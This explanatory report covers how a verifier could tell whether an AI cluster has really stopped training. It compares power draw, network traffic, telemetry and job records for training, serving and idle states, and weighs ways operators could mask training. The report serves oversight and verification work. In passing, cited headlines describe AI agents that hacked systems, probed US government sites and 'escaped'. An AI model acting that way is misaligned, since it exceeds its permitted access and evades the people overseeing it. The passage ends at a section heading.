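# Telling whether an AI cluster has stopped training: evidence from power, network traffic, telemetry and job records

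## What a claimed pause asserts and what a cluster does in each state

Training an AI model means running it on data and changing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Developers do this on clusters, which are groups of accelerators wired together so that thousands of them can work on one model. Accelerators are the chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic. They can also serve a finished model, running it with fixed weights to answer requests, or stand idle. Researchers who asked how an outsider might tell these uses apart mostly had future treaties in mind. The question became more immediate in the summer of 2026 because developers began to announce their own training pauses.

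The announced pauses differ considerably in what they cover. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Work on customer-facing products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks, which the public learned only afterwards. OpenAI paused a second time in late September. Most recently, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest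 AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its latest model from November to January.

Suppose a developer says it has stopped training, but the building still draws power because customers are using its products. Deciding whether to believe the developer depends on what the accelerators would be doing if training had stopped and what they would be doing if it had continued.

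### One training iteration

A training run repeats one cycle, called an iteration, a very large number of times. For a language model, each iteration begins with a batch of text, which the software divides among the accelerators. In the forward pass, each accelerator runs its share through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software scores how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error.

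The backward pass takes about twice the computation of the forward pass. At each layer, the chip must do two matrix multiplications, each roughly the size of the one in the forward pass. One finds the gradients of that layer's weights, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. As a rule of thumb, a model with N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass. With 100 billion weights, that is 200 billion operations forward and 400 billion back, so training on a token takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone.

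Each accelerator now holds gradients from only its own share of the text. The accelerators exchange and combine these gradients. None can continue until the exchange is complete, so the slowest one sets the pace for all. Finally, in the optimizer update, the software uses the combined gradients to change the weights. A cluster that runs forward passes without ever updating the weights is not training.

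*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the cycle as a high-power compute phase followed by a lower-power communication phase, repeating about once a second. The simulated compute phase takes between 55% and 80% of each cycle. An overheating chip or a congested link can disrupt this rhythm by slowing the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. The two-phase model is somewhat idealized, since operators often overlap part of the communication with the backward pass, which makes the dip in power shallower.

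It fits pretraining better than it fits reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates many attempts at a task, and software scores them before the gradients are computed and the model is updated. Generating the attempts is physically the same work as serving, and it can take up much of the run. This matters because OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning in August.

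### Serving, idling and pausing

Serving a language model has two phases. In prefill, the accelerators process the whole prompt at once in a short burst of heavy arithmetic. In decode, they produce the answer token by token and must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed usually limits them more than arithmetic speed. The server handles many requests together as a batch so that each fetch serves many requests. Modern systems use continuous batching, in which finished requests leave the batch and new ones join at every step.

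Decode has its own rhythm, but the mix of requests changes from step to step, so Kimpson and colleagues model decode as broadband noise with no characteristic frequency. They chose the amplitudes themselves rather than taking them from a measured facility. Serving also needs less long-distance communication than training, because copies of a model that answer different users have no gradients to share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this difference to propose groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a link to the outside that is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients.

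Because of the backward pass, training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as serving. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a basic physical constraint, because an operator can shift the energy use in time but cannot remove it without giving up the weight updates. That seems right, but the ratio holds per token, and a verifier, the outside party that checks what the cluster runs, seldom knows how many tokens a cluster has processed. A site that serves three times as many tokens as another site trains on does the same amount of arithmetic. Decode also uses the chips less efficiently than a forward pass over a large batch, so the ratio in measured energy need not be three. The backward pass is therefore a reason to expect some difference between training and serving, but experiments have to show how large it is in practice.

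An idle accelerator is powered on but runs no job. It draws some power, though well below what it draws when running one. It can be idle for many reasons, including a gap between jobs, a fault elsewhere in the cluster, spare capacity, or a paused run.

A paused run has stopped updating weights but can start again. The operator may leave the weights and optimizer state in the accelerators' memory, in which case the accelerators look idle except that their memory is full. Probably more often, the operator saves the run to storage as a checkpoint, which developers do regularly in case of a crash, and uses the accelerators for other work. The cluster can then be busy serving customers while the half-trained model remains in storage.

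An ended run may leave exactly the same traces as a paused one. The two runs differ in what the operator intends, and perhaps in whether it has deleted the checkpoint, which a verifier could confirm only by accounting for every copy. OpenAI claimed only to have paused. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. Readings of power, network traffic or chip activity cover only the hours in which someone took them, so they cannot show that a stopped run will stay stopped. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, so there is no run to observe stopping, and a verifier could only watch for one that starts early.

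### Four claims that need different evidence

"We have stopped training" can mean at least four things, and the evidence that would settle one of them may be useless for another.

| Claim | What would refute it | What support for it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The site is off | Substantial power draw | Meters on every supply, including generators and batteries |
| The site is idle | Sustained arithmetic on any accelerator | Readings that cover every accelerator, or site power that never leaves the idle level |
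| The site only serves | One optimizer update | A reliable way to tell training from serving on every busy accelerator, at all hours |
| No training above a permitted size is running | A run whose total computation exceeds the limit | An account of the accelerators' time that leaves too little unexplained for such a run |

The first two claims are the easiest to check and the least likely to come up, since a developer with paying customers is unlikely to switch everything off. The third is difficult to check because serving and training both keep the accelerators busy. The fourth allows some training, so the verifier has to establish how large the run is.

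OpenAI's August statement comes closest to the fourth claim, but OpenAI drew the line partly by purpose (models intended for deployment) and by method (reinforcement learning). Detecting an optimizer update on an OpenAI cluster that month would not have contradicted the statement, because OpenAI said some training was continuing. The September pause had a different scope. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI employee Micah Carroll as saying that all inference for the company's most capable models also remained stopped. To check that, a verifier would need to know which model the accelerators are running, which a power meter cannot show.

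For the fourth claim, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. For example, a site with 10,000 accelerators has 3.36 million chip-hours over two weeks. If the operator can account for 90% of them, 336,000 remain unexplained, equivalent to 1,000 accelerators running continuously. That is too few for a forbidden run that needs a million chip-hours at this site within those two weeks, but enough for one that needs 200,000. Over three such periods, the unexplained total would exceed a million. Several sites may also share one run, which is why Scher and Thiergart think verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

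### Why absence is harder to prove

A verifier can show that a cluster is training with one good piece of evidence from one place and time, but showing that it is not training means covering all the accelerators for the whole period, with a test sensitive enough that finding nothing is evidence that no training took place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification along these lines into checking that declared uses are what the operator says they are and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for everything in the known data centres and also establishing that no hidden ones exist, which inspecting one building cannot do, however thorough the inspection.

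Their framework concerns the use of thousands of chips over several months, but the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. A method that needs months of records to reach a firm conclusion may suit a treaty but be too slow to confirm a two-week pause.

Any test will also miss some training and flag some permitted work by mistake. Its detection rate is the share of training that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work that it flags. Suppose a verifier has 1,000 one-hour recordings from a cluster, of which 20 contain training and 980 contain only serving. A test with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 19 of the training hours and 49 of the serving hours, so 49 of its 68 alarms are wrong. If all 1,000 hours had contained only serving, the test would still have raised about 50 alarms. An alarm is a reason to look more closely, and a verifier who treated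 each one as a breach would eventually accuse every honest operator.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses telemetry, which is an accelerator's readings about its own operation. When no one had targeted the classifier's weak points, it had a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. At that false-alarm rate, checking an accelerator that never trained every thirty seconds would produce about 88 false alarms a day. Repeated measurements help identify these, but less than they would if the errors were independent, because an unusual serving job that is misclassified once will probably be misclassified again.

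The verifier can trade false alarms against missed training by moving the threshold at which the test raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms in order to miss less, and a cloud company to prefer fewer false accusations against its customers. Kimpson and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate first. They start by assuming the declared work is what ran, let the test wrongly reject that assumption in, for instance, 1% of recordings, and then work out how much training the test catches. If the test raises no alarm, the recording is compatible with the declaration, but this does not prove that the declaration is true. An alarm does not prove training either, because their meter detects a regular cycle and other machinery can have one too.

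### Who is checking

What counts as good evidence also depends on who collects it. A cloud provider that rents machines to a developer is best placed to collect it. The tenant controls its own programs but not the hardware or system software, so the provider can read the telemetry directly and knows which machines the tenant rented and when. But the provider sees only its own machines, so if a tenant split a run among several providers, each would see only part of it.

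The operator owns everything an on-site inspector would examine, including the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold in this case only if protected hardware stops the operator from switching off or forging the telemetry. Inspectors can instead bring their own instruments. Baker and colleagues discuss taps on the network cables, which intercept the data that accelerators exchange, and sensors for physical quantities such as power, along with staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They judge that an operator could probably get around the technical methods until research advances considerably. Interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Various groups have proposed inspection procedures that cover what an inspector would do and in which order.

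An outsider with no access has satellite images, public records and whatever the company publishes. Baker and colleagues class these as supplements to the sturdier methods. National intelligence agencies can learn more, but other parties may find it hard to check the agencies' reports. Everyone else, including most people who read about the pauses of 2026, relies mainly on the developer's own statement. In Nolan's article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calls for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

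## Power draw measured in working clusters

Power draw is a good indicator of whether a cluster is busy, but less good for identifying the work it is doing. Most published measurements come from NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which are at least a generation behind the newest accelerators. Newer chips draw more power, so the measured ratios between idle, serving and training power probably apply to them better than the measured wattages do.

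### Idle, serving and training on one server

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured the power draw of H100s at a US national laboratory ten times a second. An idle H100 drew 72.5 W, about a tenth of its 700 W limit, and a stress test raised this to 696 W. Each of the laboratory's servers, or nodes, has four H100s and two CPUs, with a combined rating of 3.52 kW. An idle node drew about 420 W. When a node served Llama-3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, its power rose with the number of requests and levelled off near 2.8 kW at 25 requests a second. Further requests slowed the answers but barely changed the power.

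Power draw levels off in the same way during training. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected power traces from 405 serving runs and 1,788 fine-tuning runs (further training of an already trained model). In both, larger models and larger batches raised power draw only until the chip neared its limit. After that, extra work took more time instead of more power, so a chip near its limit may be serving or fine-tuning.

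Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a whole node with eight H100s, including the fans, memory and storage that Vercellino and colleagues left out. The manufacturer rates this node at 10.2 kW. It drew 1.86 kW when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a model built on Llama 2. It reached only about 8.4 kW in a stress test of all its processors at once, so an inspector should not expect a training site to draw its rated power. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that the most demanding training jobs drew about the same average power per node whether they ran on one node or several.

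Training can also draw much less power. When Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier on the same node in batches of 512 images, the median draw was 4.68 kW, 59% of the figure for the Llama model. Batches of 4,096 images raised it to 6.26 kW and cut the training time from 26 hours to 5. The slower run was still updating weights, so moderate power draw is no evidence against training.

A run paused in memory may be hard to identify from power draw, even though a chip that holds a model draws more than an empty one. Wang and colleagues measured 126 W for an H100 with a model loaded and no requests to answer, compared with the 72.5 W that Vercellino and colleagues found for an empty H100. But on another machine, where Wang's group had locked the chip's clock speed, a loaded H100 drew only 78 W, so a machine's settings can evidently matter as much as what is in its memory. A higher draw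 also wouldn't by itself distinguish a paused run from a server waiting for customers, which has a model loaded too.

### The pattern from second to second

Average power draw leaves out most of what distinguishes training from serving. In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) recorded the power draw of A100s every tenth of a second while fine-tuning three older language models. RoBERTa took about a second per iteration. Its power dipped slightly between the forward and backward passes, and further at the end of the iteration, when the chips synchronize. At that second dip, RoBERTa still drew 75% of the chips' rated power, while GPT-NeoX fell to 50% and Flan-T5 to 20%, which is the idle level. The depth of the dip therefore varies widely among models that are training normally.

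Other interruptions add slower dips. Wang and colleagues found that power fell nearly to the level of an active but unoccupied GPU whenever a fine-tuning run saved a checkpoint. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 16 nodes, total power swung between about 12 and 48 kW. Much of the swing came from evaluation phases, in which the partly trained model produces test images. Generating images doesn't update the model's weights, so some of the most conspicuous power swings in a training run come from work that resembles serving.

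Power draw follows a different pattern during serving. Each request causes a short spike during prefill, then a longer period of lower power during decode. In Wang's tests, the chips did not fall back to idle between requests under continuous load, and their power varied by about 20 W. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the chips did fall back to idle and their power varied by about 1,100 W, so deep dips alone do not identify training.

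Serving can even be periodic. In some of their tests, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running, all with answers of similar length, so each set of requests started and finished together and the next set followed in a regular cycle. Ordinary customers are unlikely to produce this pattern, but a company running a model over many similar documents might come close. A test that treats every regular rhythm as training could misclassify such a job.

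A meter must take more than two readings a second to follow a one-second cycle in power draw. Latif and colleagues sampled once a minute, so they could measure how much power training drew but not how the draw rose and fell within each cycle. Wang and colleagues report that the built-in sensors of the A100 and H100 measure only part of the time and may average what they measure. An inspector's own current probes could avoid this problem.

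### Why the swings of training reach the site meter

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, and each one's power draw varies around its average with a standard deviation of 200 W. If they all rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the total is 10,000 × 200 W, or 2 MW. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels, and the standard deviation of the total is only √10,000 × 200 W, or 20 kW.

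Training is close to the synchronized case because the accelerators wait for one another in every iteration. Serving is closer to the independent case because users send requests at different times, but chips that share one copy of a model still draw more or less power together. With eight chips per copy, there are 1,250 independent copies. The power draw of each varies by 1.6 kW, and the total varies by about 57 kW, which is about 35 times less than in training.

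Patel and colleagues found this contrast in production clusters. Their study, the first version of which dates from 2023, was about fitting more servers onto the same power supply. It proposed POLCA, a system that would let operators add 30% more servers to serving clusters and restrain their power at busy moments. The case for it rested on a comparison of training and serving clusters:

| | Training | Serving |
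|---|---|---|
| Peak draw, as a share of provisioned power | 97% | 79% |
| Largest change within 2 seconds, as a share of provisioned power | 37.5% | 9% |
| Usual pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | A daily cycle with small short-term changes |

Newer evidence supports the part about training. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, includes a production trace from H100 racks. The chips ran near their limit while computing and could fall almost to idle while communicating. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every third of a second to every five seconds. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 MW and 7 MW. In a training trace it analyses, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart,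 much further apart than the one-second cycle that inspectors might expect.

The newer evidence on serving is thinner. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that training causes repeated fluctuations across whole facilities and that serving does not create similar patterns. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) likewise attributes the load of serving to differences between requests rather than to synchronized phases. But Choukse and colleagues recorded no serving cluster, and Patel and colleagues' comparison of training and serving fleets still seems to be the best published. It predates the spread of AI agents, which can work through the night without a user present and may flatten the daily cycle.

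The daily cycle exists because people ask more questions while they are awake, and people in the same region are mostly awake at the same time, so their demand doesn't average out as the second-to-second variation does. Vercellino and colleagues used request records from Microsoft's cloud to simulate a year at a 1 MW serving site. Power rose after 9 in the morning, fell after 10 at night and was lower at weekends. A simulated 10 MW site that only trained and fine-tuned models also had a daily cycle, because researchers start most of their jobs during the day. At both sites the cycle faded as more of the machines were in use. A flat load may therefore mean one long training run or a popular service with no machines to spare.

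### A 100 MW site in each state

A site whose servers have a combined rating of 100 MW, excluding cooling, would hold about 9,800 of the eight-GPU nodes that Latif and colleagues measured, or 78,000 H100s. Latif's group did not measure serving, so the serving figures below use the nodes of Vercellino and colleagues, scaled by those nodes' rating of 3.52 kW.

| State of the whole site | Measured or assumed draw per node | Site total |
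|---|---|---|
| Idle (Vercellino and colleagues) | 0.42 of 3.52 kW | 12 MW |
| Idle (Latif and colleagues) | 1.86 of 10.2 kW | 18 MW |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 of 10.2 kW | 46 MW |
| Serving at night, with half the nodes idle | 1.61 of 3.52 kW on average | 46 MW |
| Training a language model | 7.92 of 10.2 kW | 78 MW |
| Serving at full load | 2.8 to 2.9 of 3.52 kW | 80 to 82 MW |

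The two idle figures differ partly because Latif and colleagues counted fans and other parts that keep running when the processors are idle. By either figure, an idle site would draw clearly less power than a busy one. But training a language model and serving at full load differ by only a few megawatts, which is too small a gap to mean much because the nodes and the equipment metered were different.

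Studies differ even on whether training or serving has the higher peak power draw relative to its rating. In the simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, the serving site peaked at 80% of its rating and the training site at 73%, whereas Patel and colleagues found that training peaked well above serving in production. The simulated language-model jobs gave each GPU one example at a time and kept moving data to and from ordinary memory, which probably left the GPUs waiting more than a developer would tolerate in an expensive run. A verifier who set a threshold from one of these studies could mistake training for serving, or the reverse, in the other.

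The swings distinguish training from serving much better. If Patel and colleagues' percentages held for the whole site, training could change the load by up to 37.5 MW within two seconds, and serving by up to 9 MW. The serving figure is probably too high for a large site, because it comes from rows of racks, and the variation of many rows would partly cancel.

If only a tenth of the site trains while the rest serves, the training part can swing by at most 3.75 MW in two seconds, which is less than the largest swings the serving part might produce. Someone looking at the power trace could easily miss the training swing. Software might still detect a small swing that repeats regularly for hours, and Kimpson and colleagues test this in simulations.

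### How operators smooth the load

Even an operator with nothing to hide has reason to remove the swings. A grid must match supply to demand at every moment, and power plants cannot follow a load that jumps by tens of megawatts every second. According to NVIDIA, generators can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

Regular swings in load are also dangerous because long transmission lines and turbine shafts have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of them can build up an oscillation. Some of these frequencies lie in the range where Choukse and colleagues found most of the variation in training. They cite an incident in January 2019, when an unstable power plant in Florida drove an oscillation with a source of about 200 MW, which ended only once the plant was taken offline. Utilities may therefore limit how fast a data centre's load can change, how far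 it can move within a second or so, and how strongly it can vary at the dangerous frequencies.

One remedy is filler computation, in which software monitors each GPU and, when activity drops, runs matrix multiplications just to draw power. Firefly, a version that Choukse and colleagues built, could hold the chips at up to 100% of their rated power and slowed the training job by less than 5%. It needed readings every millisecond, which occupied many CPU cores. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software that the company validated on real training jobs.

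NVIDIA's GB200 has a smoothing feature in the chip's own power controller. The operator sets a minimum power level, limits on how fast power may rise and fall, and how long the chip stays at the minimum after its work stops. In a simulation on their production trace, Choukse and colleagues found that a minimum of 90% of rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues considered its expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, while Oracle puts it at one to two years, depending on use. If Oracle is right, operators may prefer to reserve the feature for the jobs that need it most.

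In tests by Patel and colleagues, a power cap lowered the peaks in power draw during training and left the troughs mostly unchanged, so the swing became smaller. But the chips slow down when they reach the cap.

Energy storage avoids most of the waste. A battery or capacitor charges while the accelerators communicate and discharges while they compute. NVIDIA's newer GB300 racks contain capacitors, but according to Jensen and colleagues these cover only changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. They say power limits or filler must handle longer ones. Their prototype adds a battery to the rack. When the rack's load fell by 80% almost at once, the power supplied to it changed gradually over tens of seconds. Other operators put large batteries at the site's connection to the grid.

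An inspector who knows where the smoothing happens can choose a better place to measure. A battery at the grid connection does not smooth the power swings inside the building, so a meter on a rack could still record them. If the battery is in the rack, the meter has to go between the battery and the accelerators. Filler computation and minimum power levels are harder to get around because they change the accelerator's own power draw.

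They seldom remove the swing altogether, because they are meant to protect the grid and utilities usually tolerate some variation. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by 10 MW. The GB200 feature cannot meet that limit alone, because its minimum goes no higher than 90% of rated power and short peaks can reach 110%, a range of 20% of rated power. A training site that meets its utility's limit might still have a regular swing of several megawatts.

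The developers with the largest training runs have the most reason to install power smoothing, and they might do so years before anyone asks them to prove they have paused training. A smooth load is therefore weak evidence of whether an operator is honest. An inspector could ask for the smoothing settings and battery records, which the operator would need anyway.

### Why a load falls when training has not stopped

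Power may not drop after an announced pause if the operator moves its accelerators from training to serving, as the 100 MW example suggests. Many drops in power also have causes unrelated to a pause.

The shortest drops in power are part of training itself. Besides the dip in each iteration, Jensen and colleagues list checkpoints, restarts, hardware faults and stalled communication, some of which recur every few minutes. A failed job can leave thousands of accelerators idle while engineers find the broken part, and a repair to the cooling or power supply may keep a whole hall off for days. Power readings look the same whether a run crashed or the developer chose to stop it.

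Problems on the grid can cause much larger drops. After a transmission line fault in July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centre load in Northern Virginia disconnected, within 82 seconds according to Vercellino and colleagues. Data centres disconnect to protect their equipment. The computers may keep running on batteries or generators, so a meter at the grid connection could read almost zero while training continues.

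Some operators also reduce their load on request, which is known as demand response. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes work by Emerald AI, with NVIDIA, National Grid and others, on AI data centres that cut their power when grid demand peaks while protecting priority work. If the operator counts a training run as priority work, other jobs will be cut back and the run will continue. Even a run whose power is reduced need not stop. Patel and colleagues lowered the clock speed of GPUs that were fine-tuning GPT-NeoX and Flan-T5, which cut peak server power by 22% and performance by only 10%. At the 100 MW site, a similar cut during language-model training would lower the load from 78 MW to about 61 MW while the run continued at 90% of its speed.

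## Network traffic in training and in serving

If the operator of the 100 MW site moved every accelerator from training to serving, the power draw might barely change. The traffic between the accelerators would change, because training and serving send different data to different places. A verifier who can record that traffic may be able to tell training from serving when power readings can't. But heavy traffic is no longer good evidence of training, because operators now serve large models across many machines, which also exchange a lot of data.

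### What moves during training

Operators divide a training run among accelerators in several ways at once, and each way produces its own traffic. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different text and combine their gradients at the end of the iteration. They usually do this with an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients and gives every copy the total. In a common variant, each accelerator stores only a slice of the weights. It gathers the other slices when it needs them, then sends each part of its gradients to the accelerator that stores the matching slice. *MonkeyTree* (2026), a study of congestion in shared training clusters, treats both as the same kind of traffic because their volume and pattern match.

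Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different accelerators, which pass activations (the model's intermediate results) forward and gradients back. Tensor parallelism splits a single layer among accelerators, which takes so much communication that operators usually keep it inside one server. Most traffic between servers is therefore data-parallel. *MonkeyTree* reports 7.5 times as much data-parallel traffic as pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times as much for a GPT model.

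Training also writes checkpoints to storage. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese production cluster of 800 H100s with separate networks for the GPUs and storage. They designed the storage for jobs such as training a model with 70 billion weights on 256 GPUs and writing a checkpoint of several terabytes every hour. At the planned 100 GB/s, writing 3 TB takes half a minute. A serving cluster reads weights when it loads a model but has little reason to write terabytes on a schedule. Regular large writes are therefore a useful sign of training, but not conclusive, because Konishi and colleagues also planned for up to 100 servers that store data they generate.

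### What moves during serving

In serving, users' requests and the answers cross the site boundary, but they are mostly text and produce little traffic. Most of the traffic is internal, and much of it uses the same operations as training. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) lists all-reduces, gathers, scatters and pipeline transfers among the communications of serving. Serving uses these operations because a model too large for one accelerator has to be split, as it does in training. An all-reduce on the network therefore does not by itself show that a cluster is training.

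The size of each exchange is more informative. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the gradients as the number of weights times the bytes per value, and the size of the activations as the number of tokens in process times the number of values representing each token times the bytes per value. For a model with 70 billion weights and two bytes per value, the gradients are 140 GB. If the model represents each token by 8,192 values and is writing 64 answers at once, the activations are about 1 MB per exchange, although the accelerators repeat the exchange in every layer for each new token.

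Many large models now contain sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. When the experts are on different accelerators, each accelerator sends its tokens to the chosen experts and receives the results. This exchange, called all-to-all, happens in every layer with experts, during both training and serving.

The prompt cache is specific to serving. It holds the values that the model computes for each prompt token during prefill, and decode requires all of them. Many operators run prefill and decode on separate machines, so the cache has to cross the network before the answer can begin. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, calculate that a 100,000-token prompt for Llama 3.1 405B produces a 48 GB cache, which would take almost a second to send over a 400 Gb/s link. They name Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot as a production-scale service that works this way.

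Operators can also keep caches for reuse. An application may send the same long document or set of instructions with every question, and fetching the stored cache is often faster than computing it again. *CALVO* (2026) describes pools that store caches in the spare memory of many servers, and predicts that this "network-intensive" kind of serving will become mainstream.

### The same model in both states

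Serving generates less network traffic than training, by an amount that depends mostly on how the operator serves the model. For example, suppose the model with 70 billion weights runs on 256 H100s, in 32 servers of eight GPUs each. If each GPU has a 400 Gb/s link, as in the SAKURAONE cluster, a server can send 400 GB/s.

For training, suppose that each server holds one copy of the model and that the servers carry out the all-reduce in a ring. Each server passes partial sums to its neighbour until every part of the total is complete, and then the finished parts travel round the ring. In each iteration, a server sends

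2 × 31/32 × 140 GB ≈ 271 GB

and the 32 servers together send 8.7 TB. If an iteration covers a million tokens and each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, the iteration lasts about four seconds. The exchange needs at least 0.7 seconds of that. Averaged over the whole iteration, the cluster sends about 2,100 GB every second.

The simplest arrangement for serving is again one copy of the model per server, so the servers have nothing to exchange with each other. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume that a large serving cluster at full capacity produces 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, each in about 200 bytes of packaging. At that rate, 256 GPUs produce 0.1 GB/s of traffic, about 20,000 times less than in training.

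Suppose that half the servers do prefill and half do decode. A prompt of 4,000 tokens has a cache of 1.3 GB, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026). At the same computing speed as before, 16 servers can process about 89 such prompts a second, so the caches add up to 120 GB/s of traffic. This shrinks the gap between training and serving traffic from a factor of 20,000 to about 18.

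Reusing stored caches can raise serving traffic to the training level, because servers can send the caches without computing them first. If every server loads two stored caches of 100,000 tokens each second, the cluster moves as much data as it did in training. Sending tokens between experts can raise serving traffic above the training level. Suppose a different model has 60 expert layers and sends each token to eight experts in each layer, as 7,000 two-byte values each time. At 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, this traffic could reach 6,900 GB/s if every chosen expert were on another server. An operator would try to place the experts so that less of it crosses the network.

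| Work on the 256 GPUs | Main traffic between servers | Average for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Gradients | 2,100 GB/s |
| Serving, one copy per server | Requests and answers | 0.1 GB/s |
| Serving, separate prefill and decode, 4,000-token prompts | Prompt caches | 120 GB/s |
| Serving, two stored 100,000-token caches per server per second | Prompt caches | 2,100 GB/s |
| Serving a model with 60 expert layers | Tokens on their way to experts and back | Up to 6,900 GB/s |

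Newer models need smaller caches. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* gives cache sizes of 0.12 to 0.27 GB at 4,000 tokens for several 2026 models, a fifth or less of the figure for the older Llama. It argues that total traffic is unlikely to fall in proportion, because traffic also grows with the number of users and the length of their prompts. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) finds that existing data-centre links are fast enough for cache transfers, so a company that only serves models has a legitimate use for the fast network that training needs.

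A threshold on traffic volume would therefore work only at a site where the verifier knows how the operator serves models. The traffic pattern still differs between training and serving. In data-parallel training, all copies of the model exchange data with each other at the same time and at regular intervals, and each copy exchanges an amount of data as large as the model. Copies that serve different users have no such exchange.

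### Recordings from production clusters

The best evidence that this pattern is visible in practice comes from Huawei's cloud. Customers rent machines there for training without telling Huawei how their jobs are set up, which makes slow jobs hard to diagnose. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the jobs from network switch records, which can be collected without touching the customer's software. Each record covers one flow, a single transfer between two addresses, and gives its start time, source, destination, size, duration and the switches it passed through.

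The method first groups GPUs that communicate with each other, since GPUs in different training jobs don't need to exchange data. It then merges groups that occupy the same servers, because tensor-parallel traffic inside a server never reaches the switches. It found 19 training jobs from one minute of records on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the customers confirmed them.

The next step is to find the longer gaps between iterations and to classify each pair of communicating GPUs by the sizes of its flows. Pipeline transfers all have the same size, while a data-parallel exchange breaks up into flows of several sizes. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, one minute of records was enough to classify every pair correctly. In a test on 1,024 GPUs, the reconstructed timing of the iterations differed from the software's own logs by at most 0.3%. The data-parallel flows usually ran at 100 to 180 Gb/s.

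Other work supports the finding that training traffic is repetitive. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) examines a recording from 256 A100s training an 18-billion-weight model. Flows competed for the same links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct patterns. *ChipLight* (2026) notes that when accelerators exchange data in rings, most of the traffic runs between neighbours and many other links stay idle.

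There is much less evidence about serving traffic. The cache sizes and transfer rates above come from calculations and simulations, and there seems to be no comparison of network traffic in training and serving fleets like the one Patel and colleagues made for power.

No one appears to have published a tested classifier that separates training from serving by network traffic. The system of Jiang and colleagues comes closest, but they ran it on a platform where the jobs were all training jobs. On a serving cluster, it might well mistake serving for training, because prompt caches vary in size with the length of the prompt and the method's rule would classify flows of several sizes as data-parallel training. *NVBleed* (2025) shows on a much smaller scale that delays on the links between GPUs can reveal which program is running. Its test covered eight scientific applications and ten neural networks,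 but all ten networks were training, so it did not cover serving. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari have measured detection and false-alarm rates for their telemetry classifier.

Developers of a traffic classifier would have to test it on the difficult cases: models with experts on many servers, pooled caches, and the loading of a new model onto a whole fleet at once, which sends weight-sized data to every copy without any training. Reinforcement learning would be difficult for a different reason. The machines that generate attempts may have the same traffic as ordinary serving, but they need the new weights after an update. A supposed serving fleet that receives a full set of weights every few minutes would therefore be suspicious, even if the verifier could not find the machines that produced them.

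### Where a tap has to sit

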